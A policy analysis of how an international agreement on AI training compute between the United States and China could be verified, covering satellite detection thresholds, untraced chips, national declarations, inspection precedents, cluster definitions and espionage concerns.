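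Governments could use parts of this system without accepting the ban on training. For example, they could agree to register only clusters above 10,000 H100e and set no limit on what the owners do with them. The threshold they chose would determine how small a site inspectors have to be able to find.

### How small a site can inspectors find?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that the search for undeclared sites would fail first as the threshold falls. The table combines the paper's estimates of power and visibility with the draft treaty's estimates of how quickly a cluster could reach 10²⁴ operations.

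| Cluster | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | How visible it is, if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | about 100 MW | 3 hours | Hard to miss |
| 10,000 H100e | about 10 MW | 1 day | Usually detectable by its cooling equipment |
| 1,000 H100e | about 1 MW | 12 days | Cooling looks like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 H100e | about 0.1 MW | 4 months | Nothing distinctive from outside |

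The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin, coming largely from one test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than a public program. But the test did not involve anyone trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed, undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

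A 10-megawatt threshold also corresponds to different amounts of computing power in the two countries. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus, 10 megawatts of IT power supports about 5,000 H100e, compared with about 12,000 at xAI's Colossus 2. A site with Huawei's chips is therefore easier to find than an American site with the same computing power. That advantage will shrink as Chinese chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt rises by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, the computing power that fits under 10 megawatts would double in about 18 months.

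Better algorithms add to the problem. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The threshold in an agreement meant to prevent a particular ability would therefore have to keep falling, towards sizes too small for satellites to pick out.

The number of sites to check also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so inspecting the data centers above 10 megawatts would be a task of similar scale. Inspecting the smaller ones would take a far bigger agency than any that exists for arms control.

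Satellites are the only main physical method a government can use without permission, which is why the Federation of American Scientists sees a role for them in future agreements. Aircraft can take sharper pictures but need access to the other country's airspace. Electricity records can reveal a steady, round-the-clock load, but only if the utilities share them. Business records and staff interviews can reveal smaller sites, though such sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

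### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Inspectors would need to search less if they knew where every chip had gone. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to show how far the public is from knowing this. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million are attributed to China without a named owner, and about 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

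These are counts of chips, which differ in speed. If the untraced chips were as fast as H100s on average, they would be enough for 45 clusters of 100,000 H100e. The Chinese portion would be enough for 11, or about eight if it consisted entirely of Huawei 910Cs. One such cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations, the usual threshold for a very large training run, in about two weeks.

Most of the untraced chips are probably in ordinary data centers whose owners nobody has identified yet. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them and leave around a million untraced, though that figure is a rough guess rather than a calculation. A million chips would still be enough for about ten large clusters. Even for many of the traced chips, outsiders know which company bought them but not which building they are in, because Epoch AI's database of sites covers only about 46 percent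 of the world's AI compute.

A cluster of 100,000 chips is half a percent of 20.2 million, so records would have to be accurate to within half a percent to rule out one hidden cluster of that size by arithmetic alone. Public estimates are much less accurate than that. Manufacturers' records might be accurate enough, since they include a serial number for each chip, but they show the first buyer and not necessarily the current owner.

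China's government also doesn't monitor all of the country's AI compute. According to official figures, its automatic monitoring covered 1,370 EFLOPS in June 2026, or about 72 percent of the total. The other 28 percent is about 533 EFLOPS, or 540,000 H100e at 16-bit precision. That is enough for five clusters of 100,000 H100e, or for two or three if the official figures are double the true ones.

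The Chinese government knows about this compute, since the official total includes it. The gap is the amount Beijing would have to declare from companies' reports instead of its own measurements. The 540,000 excludes any clusters that companies never reported.

### China: quick to declare, hard to check

China could probably produce a declaration well within the draft treaty's 120 days. In its 2025 census, companies in Shanghai had less than a month to report how many chips they had at each site. A treaty register would also need serial numbers and details of how the chips are connected, so officials would have to collect more information, but they already know which companies to ask. The state telecom companies, which run many of the sites, would have little choice but to cooperate.

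Other countries would have trouble checking whether China had declared all its sites. The four large Chinese sites that Epoch AI has identified hold only about 15 to 30 percent of the country's AI compute. American intelligence agencies presumably know of more, but they might be unwilling to reveal how they found them, which would make it awkward to accuse China of leaving one out.

Smuggled chips would complicate verification even if Beijing were honest. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had reached China illegally by late 2025. At the top of that range, they would equal about half of China's official total, and their owners have good reasons not to report them. An amnesty would help. Governments could also pay owners to hand over their chips or move them to monitored sites, as the draft treaty suggests, but the United States would have to accept payments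 to people who had broken its export rules.

Production records are a better check on Nvidia's chips than on Huawei's. The United States and its allies can see most of Nvidia's supply chain, which depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and their books. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei's output in 2026 is about 50% above its median estimate, a difference large enough to fill about four clusters of 100,000 H100e each.

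China's rule that state-backed data centers must use Chinese chips makes an agreement harder to verify. The hub program makes it somewhat easier, because inspectors would know which regions to check first. The chip rule probably matters more, since inspectors couldn't tell from a list of regions whether 100,000 chips are missing.

Chinese companies rent roughly 1 million H100e abroad. The draft treaty makes each country responsible for the chips on its own territory, so Malaysia, for example, would declare a cluster there even if a Chinese company used all of it. An agreement between only the United States and China would not cover these rented chips.

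Whistleblowers could make up for some of the missing records, but they would face greater risk in China than in the United States. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. That might encourage a few people to come forward, although Beijing would probably see the offer as an attempt to recruit spies.

### The United States: more evidence, less authority

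The American government would have more to do than China's before inspections could begin. It has no list of AI data centers to give inspectors, so Congress would have to require companies to declare their chips and let foreign inspectors in.

The largest sites would still be easy to declare once the law was in place, because a handful of companies own most of them and know exactly how many chips they have. Inspectors could account for more than twice as much computing power as China officially reports by visiting only the five largest sites. Smaller companies and universities would take much longer.

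China could also check an American declaration against a lot of public evidence. Permits, tax agreements, securities filings and lawsuits describe many American sites in detail, and journalists and local opponents keep finding more. Because China can learn so much without a treaty, it has less to gain from inspections than the United States does. American negotiators might have to offer something else in return, such as looser export controls, which would increase the number of chips in China that inspectors had to track.

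The United States has so many chips that a small percentage error in its declaration could be larger than anything China was suspected of hiding. One percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is 230,000 H100e, or more than two large clusters. Nvidia sells its chips worldwide, but most of the largest sites are American. Chinese officials would also have reason to worry about a secret US government project, which could be built on federal land without a county's permission.

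### Inspecting private plants

The United States has already opened one private industry to international inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers commercial chemical plants as well as military ones, because some ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used in weapons. After ratifying it, the United States passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote rules requiring American companies to comply (Scher et al.). The same department now runs the export controls on AI chips, so it would be an obvious choice for AI inspections.

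The convention gives inspectors strong formal powers. They can interview a plant's staff, and any member country can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever demanded one. The power may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how a government would react if foreign inspectors asked to enter a sensitive site the next day.

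The draft treaty borrows challenge inspections but may weaken them. A council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve inspections by consensus. Read literally, the draft would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. Because the treaty is mainly meant to reassure the two countries about each other, it would need a clear rule against this.

A chemical inspector can test a sample for a banned substance, but an AI data center contains the same chips whether or not its owner is breaking the rules, so AI inspectors would need to stay on site or leave monitoring equipment behind. The closest American precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for the American government, though, and Congress would find it much harder to accept Chinese officials working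 permanently at an xAI campus.

If owners had to give up or move their chips, the government would probably also have to pay them. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes with fair compensation. Epoch AI puts the servers and networking for a gigawatt of IT power at $26 billion, so compensation could be very expensive, which is a good reason to let large sites stay where they are.

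### When do several sites count as one?

An agreement that applies to clusters above a certain size has to define a cluster. If it covered only single sites above 100,000 H100e, it would miss 20 sites with 5,000 each, even if fast fiber let them work together. Scher and Thiergart note that Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centers.

The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same task. This definition is sensible for a company's linked campuses, but China's government plans to connect public computing nationwide by 2028, and hundreds of computing pools have already joined its platform. If "networked to perform workloads together" covers any center that takes jobs from the platform, much of China's public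 compute could count as a single cluster.

Most of these centers probably can't train a large model together now, because they use different chips and software and fast links between them are expensive. At the reported price of 160,000 yuan a month for a one-gigabit line, a 25-gigabit link would cost about 4 million yuan ($590,000) a month. But the government is trying to remove these obstacles, so a center that is harmless on its own in 2026 might be part of a much larger system in 2028 without adding any chips.

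Inspectors should count the chips at each location and record the links between locations separately. The draft treaty's register would list the connections inside each cluster, which is a start. Inspectors could also limit those connections. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text for customers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. This might suit China's smaller centers, many of which only run finished models. It would be costly for an American company that had paid for fast links between its campuses to train on all of them at once.

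### The fear of spies

Both governments would worry that inspectors were spies. An inspector who can watch what the chips are doing might learn how a company trains its models, or find a way to steal one. To limit this risk, the draft treaty would keep data at the site, log who looks at it and forbid inspectors to take storage devices away. Baker and colleagues would rely more on equipment that confirms a claim without revealing the code or data behind it, but most of that equipment has not been built.

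Both countries would have to trust the verification equipment. American officials are unlikely to trust a Huawei chip to report its own activity accurately, and Chinese officials have the same reason to doubt an Nvidia chip. External devices attached to the chips are more promising, because engineers from both countries could examine the design before installation. But the chips' owners would worry about what else the devices were recording.

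Location is sensitive too. Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips into known sites makes them easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. But each country would also be giving its rival a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for sharing such information when they exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic nuclear weapons in a classified side agreement to the START I treaty of 1991.

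Some siting decisions make inspection harder than it needs to be. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because governments would be reluctant to let inspectors in. The federal land on offer to AI companies includes Oak Ridge and Savannah River, both of which have long histories of nuclear weapons work. In China, the difficulty is more likely to be military work inside commercial data centers. A separate building with its own entrance would help in both countries, and planning for one now would be much cheaper than adding it later.

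### Does siting matter much?

Siting arguably makes little difference to whether an agreement could work. Scher and Thiergart give three reasons to track chips instead of data centers. A government could hide a site with several thousand chips, most data centers have nothing to do with AI, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. An inspector who follows each chip from the factory to its rack doesn't need to know whether a planner or a company chose the site.

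This is right about new chips but less so about existing ones. Millions are already in use, and no government tracked them from the factory, so someone has to find them. That is easier if most are in a few large places. The draft treaty would monitor every site above 10,000 H100e from its first day, and according to the draft, this should cover most of the world's AI compute. Both countries have been making chips easier to find by building very large campuses. China's hundreds of small, half-empty centers make it harder, although merging them, as the central planning agency wants, would help.

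Political will probably matters more than siting or chip records. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after September 11, 2001, and argue that inspectors with enough access can often do without advanced technology. Governments that determined could solve most of the problems that siting creates. Congress could pass a reporting law, and Beijing could open Huawei's factories to inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have this determination, and neither government announced anything in 2026 that commits it to disclosing where its compute is.

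China and the United States could start with a much smaller step than the draft treaty, which comes with a six-stage plan for building up to it. In the second stage, before any limits on training, each country would confidentially tell the other every year where its most important AI data centers are and how large they are. For sites above 100 megawatts, this would reveal little that the other couldn't already see by satellite. Each country could also test the other's honesty by comparing the list with the sites it had already found.
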